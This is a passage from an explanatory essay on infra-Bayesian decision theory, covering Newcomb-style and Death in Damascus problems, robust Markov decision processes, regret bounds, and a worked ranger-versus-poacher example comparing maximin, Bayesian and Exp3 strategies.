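which rises with p if a is above 11/20, or 0.55. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it, so it always made the best choice. But the researchers had given it the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. It had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty, so the maximin rule played no part.

The expected reward in this problem is linear in p, so a mixture is never strictly better than the best pure choice. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach is also optimal in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, and that some of these problems require mixed strategies, but they give no figures. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death knows the agent's probabilities and independently picks a city using the same ones. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, it survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

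In HiLo, by contrast, if the partner copies the agent's probabilities in this way, an agent that goes left with probability p has an expected payoff of 2p² + (1 − p)². This is highest at p = 1, so the agent should go left for certain. In both games, the advice comes from knowing how the other player responds to the agent's policy, and pessimism isn't needed.

### What robust planning already offers

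Worst-case planning doesn't necessarily require infra-Bayesianism. In a Markov decision process, the world is in one of several states, and each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. A robust Markov decision process, which Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui studied in 2005, replaces those probabilities with sets of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in each set.

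Infra-Bayesians have a version of the Markov decision process (MDP) called the supra-MDP. *Crisp supra decision processes* introduces it with a toy problem about conserving Sumatran tigers, whose local population is either extant or extinct, and describes an algorithm for finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps. To illustrate such planning with invented numbers, suppose patrolling costs 1 per year and the population's survival for a year is worth 10. The probability of survival is between 0.8 and 0.9 with patrols and between 0.6 and 0.9 without.

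The calculation starts with the last year, when patrolling is worth at least 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and not patrolling is worth at least 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the manager should patrol. In the year before, survival is worth 10 plus the 7 from the last year, or 17. Patrolling is then worth at least 0.8 × 17 − 1 = 12.6 and not patrolling at least 0.6 × 17 = 10.2, so the manager should patrol in that year too.

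In this model, Murphy makes a new choice at every step, so the agent's beliefs are rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, and the agent can keep to its plan without an infra-Bayesian offset.

Infra-Bayesian learning theory adds more when the agent doesn't know the sets. According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on learning in robust decision processes assumes that each set is a ball around some central distribution, and that the agent trains on the central distributions, for example in a simulator. They assume neither. Their agent learns from the real environment, and over T episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, its regret grows as

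√(H²S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new one is better in the long run, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. If we scale the rewards in the same way and ignore constants and logarithms, it becomes the lower of the two only after about S⁷A episodes. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million. The new algorithm also isn't efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve √T is an open question.

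These bounds apply to problems where each round or episode starts afresh, so one mistake doesn't ruin the rest. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do when an action may have irreversible consequences, such as death.

### From inputs to advice

To get advice from the theory, a user has to supply the following.

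- Hypotheses about what might happen under each policy, with weights.
- A utility for every outcome.
- The number of rounds, because a guarantee about long-run averages is of little use over a short run.
- Enough computing power to find the policy with the best worst case.
- If randomizing is an option, an assumption about who can see the random device.

Suppose a ranger can guard one of two waterholes tonight, and a poacher will visit one of them. If that waterhole is unguarded, the poacher takes 3 animals at the north one or 1 at the south. Judging by past visits, the poacher goes north one night in five. The ranger gives this hypothesis weight w and the remaining weight to one under which the poacher could do anything. The ranger can also draw lots in private. Utility is minus the number of animals lost.

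If the ranger guards the north with probability p, the expected loss is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.8p under the first hypothesis. Under the second, the worst case is the larger of 3(1 − p) and p. The ranger should therefore choose p to minimize

w × [0.6 + 0.2p] + (1 − w) × max(3(1 − p), p).

If w is at most 15/16, the ranger should randomize, guarding the north with probability p = 3/4, which limits the expected loss to 0.75 whatever the poacher does. If w is above 15/16, the ranger should guard the south.

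A Bayesian ranger who replaced the second hypothesis with an even chance of either waterhole would never need to draw lots. The ranger would always guard the north if w were below 5/6 and the south if it were above. A poacher who could predict this would go to the other waterhole every time.

If the poacher comes every night for years, the ranger could use Exp3 instead, with the two waterholes as arms. The average loss would approach 0.75 or less, even if the poacher adapted to the ranger's past choices. If the poacher went north one night in five, the average loss would fall to about 0.6, the loss from always guarding the south. Exp3 achieves this without any hypotheses or weights, but it can't help a ranger who has to choose for only one night.
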